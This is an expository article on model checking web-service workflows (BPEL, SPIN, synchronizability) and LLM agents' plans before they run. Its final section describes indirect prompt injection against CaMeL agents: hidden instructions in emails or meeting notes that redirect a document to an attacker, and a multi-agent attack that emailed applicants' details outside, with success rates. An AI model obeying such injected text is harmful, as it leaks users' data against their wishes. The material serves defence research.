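# Model checking of web-service workflows, and of LLM agents' plans before they run

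## Composed services, agent plans and how model checking works

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system can break a given rule. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the permitted steps between them, and writes the rule in a formal logic. A program, the model checker, then searches every state the system can reach. If some sequence of steps breaks the rule, the program returns that sequence. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed the method in the early 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to circuits, communication protocols and spacecraft software. In the 2000s researchers began to use it to check workflows that combine several web services. Since 2025 others have used it to check the sequences of actions that AI agents plan.

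### Web services, agents and plans

A web service is a program, such as an airline's booking system or a bank's payment system, that other programs can call over a network by exchanging messages in a standard format. A composed service, or orchestration, calls several web services in a set order, with branches, loops and error handling. For example, it might book a flight and a hotel, then charge the customer if both bookings succeed or send an apology if either fails. In the 2000s, programmers could write such a workflow in BPEL, the Business Process Execution Language, and have a machine run it. They knew about each service from its interface, written in a standard language called WSDL, which describes how to connect to the service and which messages it exchanges. *Analysis of Interacting BPEL Web Services* (Fu, Bultan and Su, 2004) points out that WSDL gives no information about the service's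 behaviour.

In an LLM agent, a large language model does much of that programmer's work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines such an agent as a system that uses the model as a reasoning engine to select and sequence actions from a predefined set of tools. A tool is a function that the software around the model can run, such as one that searches a mailbox, deletes a file or charges a card. To make a tool call, the model outputs the tool's name and values for its parameters. The software then runs the function and passes the result back. The model's only information about a tool is its interface, which consists of a name, parameters, a result type and a description in words. A plan is the collection of tool calls an agent is to make, with their order, branches and data flow, all settled before the first call.

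Many agents never have a plan in this sense, because they make one call, read the result and then choose the next. Dantas and colleagues report that most deployed agents work this way, and they found no study that could give advance guarantees for plans an agent assembles as it goes. That leaves runtime checks, which inspect each call as the agent proposes it.

When a plan exists, one reason to check it before running it is that many steps can't be undone. After sending an email or moving money, a program can at best take another step to compensate. A runtime check that blocks a plan's third call leaves the effects of the first two in place, and if the second call charged somebody's card, blocking the third may cause the damage.

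The other reason is that testing misses rare runs. A tester tries a small share of the possible paths, so tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives an example with three processes that share a number x. The first adds 1 if x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the third sets x to 0 if x equals 200. x can reach −1, even though these conditions seem to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens if x is 200 and the second process finds that x is positive, but the third resets x to 0 before the second subtracts. The subtraction then makes x −1. A tester could run the three processes for a long time without hitting that order of events. The book also describes a bug that got past the tests for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe and froze software in a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth. Model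 checking had already discovered an identical bug.

In a workflow of services or tools, the rare run is often one in which something fails, such as when a flight sells out between the search and the booking, or the refund service times out. A test server that always returns a successful response will never produce these failures.

### The transition system

The model that a checker searches is a transition system, also called a Kripke structure. It has four parts, (S, S₀, R, L):

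- S is a finite set of states.
- S₀ ⊆ S is the set of states in which the system may start.
- R ⊆ S × S is the set of permitted steps; a pair (s, t) in R means that the system may move from s to t.
- L gives each state a label, the set of facts that hold there. The modeller picks the possible facts in advance, and each is a plain yes or no, such as "charged" or "booked".

A run is a sequence of states that begins in S₀ and follows R at every step. If R allows several steps from a state, the model includes them all without assigning probabilities, so the checker explores a failure that happens once in a million bookings just as it explores the common outcome. According to Dantas and colleagues, a state in a model of an LLM agent records information such as the progress of the task, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls, while the labels record facts such as "authenticated" or "budget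 exceeded".

The simplest kind of rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. To check it, the checker starts from an initial state and follows one sequence of steps as far as it goes, then backs up and tries the alternatives. It keeps a list of the states it has visited and a stack holding the path to the current one. If it reaches a state that breaks the condition, the stack read from the bottom is the counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the rule. For more complicated rules, the checker first builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the rule, then looks for a run that both the automaton and the model allow.

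The time for an invariant check grows in proportion to the number of reachable states and steps, and the number of states multiplies with every added variable and every process that runs in parallel. In 2008 Baier and Katoen put the limit for checkers that store states one by one at about 10⁸ to 10⁹ states. A single agent's fixed plan can be well below that limit. Twelve calls in a row with three possible outcomes each give fewer than 800,000 states, even if the model remembers every outcome. Loops, parallel agents and data with many possible values make the number grow much larger.

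### Rules about order and outcome

Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for checking computer systems in the late 1970s. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Each new operator describes a single run of the system from a given moment in that run.

| Formula | Name | True at a moment of the run if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the next moment |
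| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later moment |
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later moment |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |
| p W q | weak until | p U q holds, or p holds for good |

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F p is shorthand for "true U p", and G p for ¬F ¬p. A transition system satisfies an LTL formula if every run from every initial state satisfies it.

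LTL's operators express the order of events but not the time between them. The formula G(request → F response) requires that a response eventually follow every request, but LTL can't require it within eight minutes. The choice between the two kinds of "until" also affects what a rule requires. Suppose nobody should receive a confirmation before the booking exists. The formula ¬confirmed U booked also requires that a booking eventually take place. With ¬confirmed W booked, the rule accepts a run in which the flight was full and no confirmation went out, which is usually what the rule's author intended.

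An LTL formula describes single runs, while computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching of possible futures. CTL puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either A, "on all runs from here", or E, "on some run from here". AG p means that p holds in every reachable state, and EF p means that some run leads to a state where p holds. AG EF restart therefore means that the system can get back to a fresh start from every reachable state. No LTL formula can express this, because the run back to a fresh start must exist but the system need never take it.

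Rules also differ in how a system can break them. A safety property forbids something bad, and any run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a "bad prefix", after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For example, a cash machine breaks its rule as soon as it pays out before the customer has entered the right PIN. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and any finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, a request that has had no response may still get one later. A system that does nothing never violates a safety property, so an agent that refuses every task would satisfy any set of rules that contains only prohibitions.

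### Runs that end

Standard LTL assumes that runs go on forever, as a traffic light's do. Plans end, so researchers often read the formulas over finite runs instead, in a variant called LTLf. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines this variant in detail. The operators are the same, but "eventually" now means before the run ends, and "always" means until it ends. The last moment of a run has no next moment, so the "next" operator, X, needs a rule for that case. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for these logics in the proof assistant Lean, provides both a strong next, which is false at the end of a run, and a weak next, which is true there.

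Some formulas mean something quite different on a finite run. On an endless run, G F p means that p keeps coming back. On a finite run, both G F p and F G p mean only that p holds at the last moment. But De Giacomo and Vardi note that G(p → F q) keeps a sensible meaning, and most rules of the type "if you do this, you must later do that" have this form. The word "liveness" fits less well on finite runs. Watching part of an endless run can't refute F p, but a finished run without p does, so a counterexample can be a short, complete list of steps.

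Checkers built for endless runs can handle finite ones if the modeller adds an "end" event that repeats forever once the real work is over, with every other fact false from then on. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) showed that this can change a rule's meaning, though many people had assumed it was always harmless. They used the model checker NuSMV to test 18 rule patterns common in business processes. Seventeen kept their meaning, including "every a leads to a later b" and "no b before a". The exception was the rule that b may not come directly after a. Its usual formula contains a strong next, so on a finite run it also forbids a from coming last, which nobody had intended. Using a weak next instead removes that restriction.

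### Models that allow too much

Nobody can model a real payment service exactly, so the usual approach is to build an over-approximation, a model that includes every real run and possibly some impossible ones. If every run of the model obeys a rule, every real run does too, because the model includes all the real runs. Conversely, Baier and Katoen prove that if every rule about individual runs that holds in the model also holds in the real system, then the model must include all the real system's behaviour.

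An over-approximation can cause false alarms. A counterexample may be a run that exists only in the model, so a person has to examine it and decide whether it is real. A passing check also doesn't prove that some run reaches a goal, because that run may exist only in the model too. For example, a check of EF refunded can pass even though no customer could ever get a refund.

Leaving real behaviour out of a model is a bigger problem when a rule must hold on all runs, because the model can pass even if the missing behaviour would break the rule.

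### Charging a card and booking a flight

Take an agent with a plan of three calls: `charge_card`, `book_flight`, `send_confirmation`. The rule is that a customer who has paid must end up with a flight or with the money back:

G(charged → F(booked ∨ refunded))

If every call succeeds, the model has a single run through four states, labelled {}, {charged}, {charged, booked} and {charged, booked, confirmed}. The rule holds in all four. In the first state, "charged" is false, so no booking is required. In the second, "charged" is true, and "booked" becomes true one step later. In the last two, "booked" is already true, which satisfies the rule because "eventually" includes the present.

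Facts in this model stay true once they become true, so checking the last state of each finite run below is enough. If that state contains "charged", it must also contain "booked" or "refunded".

Now let `book_flight` have two outcomes, success and failure. The plan has no branch, so it carries on in either case, and the checker returns this run:

1. `charge_card` succeeds. The label is {charged}.
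2. `book_flight` fails. The label is still {charged}, although the state is a new one, because the plan has moved on.
3. `send_confirmation` runs. The label is {charged, confirmed}, and the run ends.

The customer has paid but has no flight. The counterexample also shows the customer receiving a confirmation for a flight that was never booked. This breaks a separate rule, ¬confirmed W booked, which was not part of the check.

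The repaired plan has a branch that calls `refund_card` and skips the confirmation if the booking fails. The model now has two complete runs, one ending in {charged, booked, confirmed} and the other in {charged, refunded}, and both satisfy the rule.

But a refund is also a tool call. If `refund_card` can fail, the rule fails again, after a charge, a failed booking and a failed refund. The agent could retry until the refund goes through, but whether that plan passes depends on whether endless runs count. If they do, the rule still fails, and the counterexample is a loop in which the refund fails and the agent retries forever. Under LTLf, which considers only finite runs, the plan passes, because the agent can leave the loop only after a successful refund, so every finished run satisfies the rule. An engineer can also add a fairness assumption that a refund retried forever must succeed at some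 point. The rule then holds over endless runs too, but only as far as that assumption is true of the bank.

The CTL rule AG(charged → EF(booked ∨ refunded)) also passes with the retry loop, since a successful refund is possible from every state. This result can't be relied on if the model over-approximates the real system, that is, if it allows runs that the system can't produce. For example, if the customer has closed the account and the bank rejects every attempt, the refund can succeed only in the model.

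A more practical design stops after three attempts and hands the case to a person. This design violates the original rule, so the rule's author has to decide whether "escalated" is an acceptable ending, like "booked" and "refunded", because no checker can make that decision.

Booking first and charging afterwards avoids some of this. Vaz and Ferreira (2011), in *Towards Automated Verification of Web Services*, modelled a travel agency that works in this order. Each booking in their model can succeed or fail, and the checker SPIN confirmed that the process always ends by charging the buyer or sending a failure notice. This order never requires a refund. However, the charge in their model cannot fail. If it could, the agency could be left holding a flight and a hotel that nobody has paid for, and the plan would need a cancellation step, which might also fail.

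The agent's intention and the rule about money hardly changed across these versions. The verdict usually depended on which outcomes each call was allowed to have, and a checker gets that list from the tool interface or from whoever fills in what the interface leaves out. WSDL lets a service declare its fault messages alongside its normal replies. If the interface of `book_flight` instead lists only a booking reference, a model that follows it literally is the first one above, and the flawed plan passes. The cautious approach is to let every call fail unless there are good grounds to rule failure out, such as a contract that fixes what holds after the call, and to accept the false alarms. Even this approach can miss failures, since none of the models above lets the agent's own software crash between the charge and the booking.

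A pass means that the model satisfies the property. It doesn't show that the model matches the tools or that the formula matches what people wanted, and the formula is easy to get wrong. Vaz and Ferreira also checked a rule that if both flight and hotel are booked, the buyer will be charged, and the rule passed in SPIN. Their formula tracks progress with a single number, which is 4 when the flight booking has finished and 5 when the hotel booking has. The condition "both are booked" became "the number is 4 and the number is 5". That can never be true, so the formula holds for any model, including one in which the agency never charges anybody.

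## Loan approval across several BPEL services, checked with SPIN

The flight-booking models above are short enough to write by hand. A BPEL process can be much longer, with parallel branches and error handlers, and translating it by hand into a checker's language can introduce mistakes. Fu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that translates the BPEL and WSDL files of several services into a model for the checker SPIN. The model keeps the contents of the messages as well as their order. They tried the program on a loan-approval process that is an example in the BPEL standard and that IBM supplied as a sample with its BPEL software.

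### Four services and their messages

A customer sends the loan process a request that includes an amount. If the amount is below a limit (10,000 in the standard), the process sends the request to another service, the assessor, which rates the loan's risk. If the assessor reports a low risk, the process approves the loan. All other requests go to a service called the approver, and the customer receives the approver's decision.

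The services exchange messages in XML, a text format in which named tags enclose each piece of data. A service's WSDL file declares, for each operation, the types of the incoming message, the reply and any faults. These types can be precise. *Model Checking Interactions of Composite Web Services* (Fu, Bultan and Su, 2004) gives the example of an investor registering for stock analysis, whose message must contain an investor number, a list of one to ten stock symbols, and either a credit-card number or an account number. The translator takes its list of messages from these declarations. For the loan process's `approve` operation, the messages are a request, a reply and a fault.

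Each service has a queue for incoming messages. A sender puts its message at the back of the receiver's queue and continues without waiting, and the receiver takes messages from the front. Fu and colleagues check rules about conversations. A conversation is the sequence of all messages in the order the services send them. In an LTL formula, each moment is one message, and the basic facts are the message's type and conditions on its contents, such as an amount above some number.

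A run counts as a conversation only if it ends with every service in a final state and every queue empty. If two services get stuck waiting for each other, their run isn't a conversation, so a rule about all conversations doesn't cover it, and deadlock needs a separate check.

### From BPEL to guarded automata

The translator first turns each service into a guarded automaton, a kind of state machine. A send step puts a message in another service's queue, a receive step takes one from the front of the service's own queue, and a local step changes only the service's own variables. Send and local steps have guards, which specify the condition for taking the step and the values to fill in. The guards use XPath, a language for picking values out of XML documents.

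| BPEL construct | Purpose | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| `assign` | copy a value into a variable | one local step |
| `receive` | wait for a message | a receive step, then a local step that stores the message |
| `invoke` | call a service and wait for its reply | a send step for the request, a receive step for the reply and a local step that stores it, with a further receive step for each declared fault |
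| `sequence` | run activities one after another | a local step from the end of each activity to the start of the next |
| `flow` | run activities in parallel | one automaton with a state for every combination of positions in the branches |
| fault handler | react to a fault | a step from the fault's exit to the start of the handler |

When the loan process calls the approver, for example, it sends the request and waits. If the reply arrives, the process stores it and continues. If the message `loanfault` arrives instead, the automaton moves to an "exception exit", which the translator connects to the handler that the BPEL file wraps around the call. Because the WSDL file declares this fault, the model automatically includes the kind of failure branch that the first flight-booking plan lacked. The model leaves out undeclared failures. It also assumes that every message arrives, so it doesn't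 cover runs in which the network loses one.

The main body of the loan process is a single `flow`, whose activities could all run at once except that six links put some of them in order. A link is an arrow from one activity to another with a condition, such as "the amount is below the limit". The translator represents each link as a true-or-false variable, which the earlier activity sets when it finishes and the later one reads in its guard. Parallel branches make the automaton grow quickly, since two branches with three states each give nine combinations.

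### Two rules about loans

The second stage of the translation produces Promela, SPIN's modelling language, which describes processes that communicate over channels. Each automaton becomes a process that runs in a loop. On each pass, the process computes which steps it could take and takes one, and SPIN explores every choice. Each queue becomes a channel of fixed length. An extra variable holds the type of the latest message so that LTL formulas can refer to it.

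XPath conditions take more work to translate. Suppose a customer may list up to ten preferred terms for the loan, and a guard checks whether any of them has a length of 6. Promela has no such query, so the translator stores the terms in an array of ten and writes a loop that searches it. This works only because the message type sets a maximum size for the list.

IBM's sample contained BPEL for the loan process but not for its partners, so Fu and colleagues wrote the customer, the assessor and the approver themselves. The generated model had seven integer variables. To keep the number of states manageable, they let each integer take only four values and lowered the loan limit to match. They then checked two rules, given here with shorter message names:

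G(request → F(reply ∨ fault))

G(request.amount > 2 → F(reply.accept ≠ yes))

The first formula requires every request to lead eventually to a reply or a fault. SPIN proved this in about two minutes after exploring 980,000 states. The second formula requires the process to reject every large loan, and SPIN refuted it in 0.2 seconds by finding a run in which the approver accepts one. The process is meant to allow this, so the counterexample revealed an error in the formula rather than in the process. The refutation was much faster because SPIN can stop at the first run that violates a formula, but must visit every state to prove one.

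Increasing the channel length from 1 to 10 barely changed the proof time. Allowing more values per integer made the time grow exponentially until memory ran out. The proof therefore covers a loan process with only four possible amounts. Extending it to real amounts takes a further argument, which is easy here because the process only compares the amount with one limit. A process that calculated interest would be harder to reduce to a few values.

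### Queues without a limit

SPIN needs a fixed channel length, but the queues in the original model can grow without limit. With such queues, no algorithm can decide for every composed service and every LTL rule whether the rule holds, even if every message and variable can take only finitely many values.

A queue without a limit can serve as unlimited memory. A machine can read the symbol at the front, put a changed symbol at the back, and work through the whole contents as often as needed. Two machines with two such queues can simulate any Turing machine, as Di Giusto, Laversa and Peters (2024) recall in *Synchronisability in Mailbox Communication*. A checker that could always decide whether two services ever send the message "done" could therefore decide whether any given program ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

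With a fixed channel length the problem becomes solvable, but the model loses every run in which more messages are waiting than the channel can hold, and one of those may break the rule. Finkel and Lozes (2017), in *Synchronizability of Communicating Finite State Machines is not Decidable*, give a small system in which this happens. It has three machines and a separate queue for each sender and receiver:

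- Machine 1 sends the message a to machine 2 twice, then sends b to machine 3.
- Machine 3 waits for b, then sends c to machine 2.
- Machine 2 either reads a, a and c in that order, or reads c first and then sends d.

If each queue holds one message, machine 1 can't send its second a until machine 2 has read the first. That read commits machine 2 to reading a, a and c, so it never sends d. If each queue holds two messages, both copies of a can wait unread while b and c go out. Machine 2 can then read c first and send d. So the rule "nobody ever sends d", applied to both unfinished and finished runs, passes with queues of length 1 but fails with queues of length 2. If machine 1 instead sends eleven copies of a, and machine 2's first option is to read eleven, the rule passes at every length from 1 to 10, the range Fu and colleagues tried on the loan process.

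### Composed services that need no queues

Fu and colleagues avoided the problem for composed services they call synchronizable, which have the same conversations with queues as when each message is sent and received in a single step. SPIN can check these services with channels of length 0, and the result holds for queues of any length.

They give three conditions that together guarantee this. A program can test them on the automata alone, with all guards removed:

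- **Synchronous compatibility.** When the services run without queues, no service is ever ready to send a message that its receiver isn't ready to take.
- **Autonomy.** In each state, a service can only send, can only receive, or has finished.
- **Lossless composition.** When the services run together without queues, each can still do everything that its own automaton allows.

Under these conditions, each service empties its queue before it sends anything, so the services could produce any of their conversations without queues.

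In one of their small examples, a requester sends a server r1 or r2, waits for the matching acknowledgement, a1 or a2, and repeats this until it sends e to finish. At the start, the requester can only send, and the server can only receive and is ready for all three messages. After r1, the server can only send a1, and the requester can only receive it. The same goes for r2 and a2, and after e both have finished. Together the requester and server can follow every path in both automata, so all the conditions hold. SPIN found 43 reachable states in this system for every queue length tried.

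If the requester can send further requests before it has read the acknowledgements, it has a state in which it can either send or receive. This breaks autonomy, and the number of states grows exponentially with the queue length. Long queues can also be harmless. In another of the examples, the requester's unread messages can accumulate without limit because it can keep sending before the server catches up, but the system meets all three conditions.

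Strict autonomy would rule out most parallel BPEL processes, because a process whose `flow` calls two services at once has a state in which it can either read one service's reply or send its request to the other. Fu and colleagues allow such states inside a block that contains every possible ordering of the branches' steps and has no loops or final states. Because the block contains every ordering, any run in which the process sends before reading has an equivalent in which it reads first. The loan process passes the test. Checking it with channels of length 0 took SPIN about as long as before, but the result now covers queues of every length.

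### What can be decided about synchronizability

A composed service that fails the three conditions may still be synchronizable, so an exact test would be useful. In the 2010s, Samik Basu and Tevfik Bultan, a co-author of the 2004 paper, published what they believed was such a test. They claimed that if a system produces the same sequences of sent messages with queues of length 1 as with no queues, it produces those same sequences with queues of any length. If so, a program could check whether a system is synchronizable by comparing two finite models.

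Finkel and Lozes showed that this is false. Their three-machine system sends the same sequences at queue lengths 0 and 1, but a new one, ending in d, at length 2. They also proved that no algorithm can decide synchronizability for systems of three or more machines if each pair has its own queues. For systems in which each receiver has a single queue, as in the model of Fu and colleagues, they found another counterexample. It contradicted theorems in papers from 2011, 2012 and 2016, but left open whether some other algorithm could decide synchronizability for these systems. The three-machine system also refuted a 2016 theorem by Akroun, Salaün and Ye about a related property called stability. Comparing lengths 0 and 1 still works if the machines form a ring and each sends only to the next.

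Di Giusto and colleagues settled part of the open question by showing that synchronizability is undecidable with one queue per receiver and designated final states. Their model is close to the one from 2004, except that messages may remain unread at the end of a run. They also found an algorithm for systems whose connections form a tree. The case where a run may stop in any state was still open when they wrote.

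The 2004 conditions are unaffected, because they guarantee only that a system that passes them is synchronizable. The three-machine system fails them. Without queues, machine 2 can never read c first, so part of its automaton goes unused and the composition is not lossless.

### A cancellation that crosses with a ticket

Many ordinary services fail the conditions. *Analysis of Communication Models in Web Service Compositions* (Kazhamiakin, Pistore and Santuari, 2006) describes a travel agency whose customers can cancel. The agency forwards cancellations to the flight service, which accepts them until a time limit and then sends the ticket. If a customer cancels just as the time runs out, the agency tries to send a cancellation while the flight service tries to send the ticket. In a model without queues, neither can send because neither is ready to receive, and the checker reports a deadlock.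 On a real BPEL system, both messages go into queues, the flight service ignores the late cancellation, and the process ends normally.

The false alarm arises because the model leaves out runs in which both messages are in transit at once, which makes the services look stuck. Fu and colleagues' tool would detect that the conditions fail and fall back on queues of fixed length, but a pass would then again hold only for queues of that length.

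Kazhamiakin and colleagues instead built a series of models that allow more and more behaviour. The most restrictive has a single queue with room for one message, while the most general has a separate queue for each type of message, so a service can read waiting messages in any order. Their tool starts with the most restrictive model and stops at the first one that allows everything the most general one does. It can also determine whether the queues in the most general model stay within some limit, because that model is a kind of Petri net, and there is a known algorithm for checking this in Petri nets. Finkel and Lozes note that synchronizability also becomes decidable if messages can arrive out of order.

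Kazhamiakin and colleagues timed the checks on versions of the travel agency with two to seven processes. They used versions in which queues make no difference, so that all the models should give the same answer. With seven processes, the times were:

| Task and checker | No queues | One queue per service | One queue per message type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that the customer succeeds only if the booking services do, NuSMV | 0.44 s | 0.64 s | 3.75 s |
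| The same, SPIN | over 1 GB of memory | over 1 GB of memory | over 1 GB of memory |
| Find a run in which everyone succeeds, NuSMV | 771 s | 1,279 s | over 1 hour |
| The same, SPIN | 2.89 s | 2.98 s | 3.27 s |

SPIN again finds a single run far more easily than it completes a proof. NuSMV handles large sets of states together and completes the proof quickly. It spent most of its time on finding a run writing out the example, and without that step it was about as fast as on the proof.

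### Other translations of BPEL

IBM, Microsoft and other companies published BPEL in 2002 to replace two earlier languages, IBM's WSFL and Microsoft's XLANG. Researchers were already checking service workflows by then. That year, Narayanan and McIlraith modelled services as Petri nets, describing each service by its preconditions and effects. Nakajima translated WSFL into Promela the same year and later did the same for BPEL. In 2003 Foster and colleagues translated a BPEL process and its design, drawn as charts of the expected messages, into a process algebra (a notation for communicating processes) and checked one against the other. Unlike Foster's group and Narayanan and McIlraith, Fu and colleagues kept the data in the messages. The earlier translations kept only the control flow, so they couldn't be used to check a rule about the amount of a loan.

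In *A Model Checking Approach to Verify BPEL4WS Workflows*, Bianculli, Ghezzi and Spoletini (2007) used a different checker, Bogor, whose input language has threads and exceptions similar to those in ordinary programming languages. This let them translate fault handlers, event handlers and BPEL's compensation handlers, which undo completed work, but they did not model the passage of time. To reduce the number of states, they can replace a numeric variable with the results of the comparisons that the process makes on it. If a process only checks whether a price is below 10,000 and, if so, whether it is below 5,000, the model can use two true-or-false variables instead of the price.

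On the loan example from Fu and colleagues' tool, Bogor explored 200,181 states and SPIN explored 980,324. When checking only the loan process for deadlock, Bogor explored 1,625 states, compared with 3,516 for Nakajima's SPIN model. A smaller model is better only if it leaves out nothing that matters, and Bianculli and colleagues had argued only informally that theirs met this condition. The LTL rule in their comparison may also differ from the original. They describe it as requiring a reply or a fault, but the printed formula accepts only the answer "yes" or a fault, so a refusal would violate it.

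The examples in these three studies came from the BPEL standard, software samples or the researchers themselves, and none of the studies reports a fault in a service that was in use. The studies show that translators could handle BPEL and that checkers could handle processes of this size, but they give little evidence of how often real BPEL processes had faults.

### Who may carry out each step

Companies also have rules about who may do which task. For example, the person who approves an order must not also sign for the goods. Calvi, Ranise and Viganò (2010), in *Automated Validation of Security-sensitive Web Services specified in BPEL and RBAC*, check such rules together with the workflow. Role-based access control (RBAC) gives permissions to roles such as "manager" or "finance clerk" and assigns people to those roles.

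The example is a purchase. Someone creates an order and someone approves it. One person then signs for the delivered goods and another countersigns. In parallel, a clerk prepares the payment. Finally, someone approves the payment. The order's approver, the signer and the countersigner must be three different people. Whoever approves the payment must have a higher role than whoever prepared it.

Calvi and colleagues turn the BPEL process into a Petri net, in which tokens mark how far each branch has got. A state consists of the number of tokens in each place of the net and a table of who has carried out which activity. A step is possible only if the tokens are in the right places and the rules allow the person to take it. Their tool starts with a formula for the initial state and works out a formula for the states reachable in one step, then in two, and so on. An SMT solver, which looks for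 values that make a logical formula true, tests whether the state in question is among them. If the process has no loops and the number of users is fixed, the search always ends. In the purchase example, no run has more than eight steps: the six activities, the split into parallel branches, and the point where the branches rejoin.

Checking the workflow and the rules together can reveal problems that neither has on its own. If only two people have permission to approve orders, sign and countersign, the workflow and the rule requiring three people are each fine separately, but no purchase can be completed. The published example contains a similar mistake. Its list of permissions gives no role the right to sign for the goods, although the text says that the manager has it, so a check that applied the list as printed would find that the process can't finish. Calvi and colleagues also applied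 their tool to a service for signing contracts digitally, modelled on an industrial case.

### What the BPEL files supplied

All these translators started from a machine-readable workflow. BPEL has a fixed set of constructs, so a translator with one rule for each can handle any process that uses only those constructs. The standard defines them in ordinary prose, and researchers had to resolve its ambiguities to formalize it, but they could do that once for the whole language.

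The WSDL files listed the messages, the type of every field, and the declared faults. A translator could use the faults to add failure branches without anyone having to think of them.

Fu and colleagues' model assumes that each service knows its partners before it starts. The model cannot represent a BPEL process that chooses a partner while it is running or starts new copies of itself as requests come in.

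WSDL doesn't describe how partner services behave, so the researchers in the loan study had to write that behaviour too. Their proof that every request gets a reply or a fault depends on what they wrote. The rule would fail if the approver sometimes never answered. Bianculli and colleagues can check a process without its partners' BPEL, but their model then treats every call as returning some value of the right type, so it leaves out partners that never answer.

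Two later projects, whose abstracts are in CLIP Lab's *Publications in Verification*, addressed this assumption. Betin-Can, Bultan and Fu (2005) gave each service a published description of its behaviour, checked the whole composition against those descriptions, and checked separately that each service's program matched its own description. Baresi and colleagues (2007) addressed outside services that change after the check. They specified what the process expects of its partners, used these expectations in model checking at design time, and turned them into checks on the partners' behaviour at runtime.

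## A security agent's plan, checked before any tool runs (CaMeLoT)

The BPEL translators worked from a program that existed before any service received a message. Most LLM agents have no such program, but agents built on CaMeL do. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, a language model writes the whole plan as a short Python program before the agent calls its first tool. CaMeL is designed to protect agents from malicious instructions in the material they read, but a model checker can also check the programs it produces. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) turns each program into a transition system and uses nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV, to check it against CTL rules before the agent runs the program.

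### How CaMeL fixes the plan

In a prompt injection attack, text that a language model reads makes it follow instructions its user never gave. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker hides the instructions in something the agent will process, such as a web page or an email. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and no known method makes it reliably follow only the request. Developers have tried training models to resist such instructions and marking untrusted text so that models can recognise it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them.

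CaMeL instead splits the work between two models, an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program, but never receives what any tool returns. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address, which the software running the program stores in a variable.

This split has a gap. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes an agent that has to send Bob a document and find his address in a file of meeting notes. A hidden instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the program is still the right one but sends the document to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and passes that record on to anything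 computed from the value, which is a form of taint. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call. In another of Willison's examples, an agent finds Bob's address in the user's last email and sends him a meeting reminder. The agent may always read the last email but may send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models this design in a small formal language, has a similar example. The injected text can't change the message's subject or body, but the recipient's address remains tainted because it came from an untrusted email.

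The privileged model needs only the request and the tool descriptions, so it can write the whole program before any tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the result a control-flow plan, a program that determines which tools run and in what order once the tools' results are filled in. Untrusted data can affect which branch the agent takes but can't add a new one. Every possible sequence of tool calls is therefore already in the program, and a checker can examine them all. Dongol's proofs about prompt injection are limited to agents of this kind, because an agent that chooses each call as it goes has no fixed plan to compare its behaviour with.

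The program may still change during a run. *ToolFence* (2026), which compares another defence with CaMeL, notes that CaMeL may regenerate the program after an error. A checker then has to check the new program too, and some tools may already have run by then.

The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents. The first, an orchestrator, asks the second to fetch job applicants' details from a database and the third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. They hid an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents' programs stayed the same, but the summary became part of the third agent's instructions, and its privileged model added a call that sent the email. Because the orchestrator's program made the same harmless calls with or without the attack, it would have passed a check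 unless the check included a rule against tainted text in another agent's instructions. Their fix passes such text through a separate channel. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channel.

### From Python to a state machine

CaMeLoT parses the program into a syntax tree and divides it into regions of four types:

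| Region | Python | Part of the state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | a call to a tool | a state for the call; the step into it records the call and where its arguments came from |
| Assignment | a computation without a tool call | a state for the assignment |
| Conditional | `if` and `else` | a branching state, a state for each side and a state where they merge |
| Loop | repetition | entry, body and exit states, with a free choice between another pass and leaving |

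CaMeL's version of Python excludes arbitrary `while` loops and uncontrolled `break` statements, so these types are enough. If one call appears inside another, the inner call becomes a separate region that comes first. The translator looks up each tool's parameter names, so a call gives the same facts whether or not the model wrote the names out.

Each state of the machine consists of a position in the program and a set of yes-or-no facts, including two about calls to each tool. For example, `call_isolate_host` is true only at the point where the plan makes that call, while `isolate_host_called` becomes true then and stays true.

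Other facts concern taint. Every variable has one of four levels:

trusted < user < untrusted < qllm

Values written directly into the program are trusted, parameters of the user's query have the level "user", outputs of outside tools are untrusted, and anything from the quarantined model has the level "qllm". A value computed from several others takes the highest level among them. For a message's recipient, the machine sets `recipient_trusted` if the level is trusted (the lowest) and `recipient_tainted` if it is untrusted or "qllm" (the top two). As printed, these definitions set neither fact for the level "user", so such a recipient fails a rule that requires a trusted recipient but passes a rule that forbids a tainted one.

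Some levels are unknown until the program runs. For example, CaMeL can treat the description of a calendar event as trusted only if the user wrote it, and it must fetch the event to identify the author. CaMeLoT marks all such values as tainted. It does not check rules about who may read a value. CaMeL enforces those at runtime, where it still checks every call.

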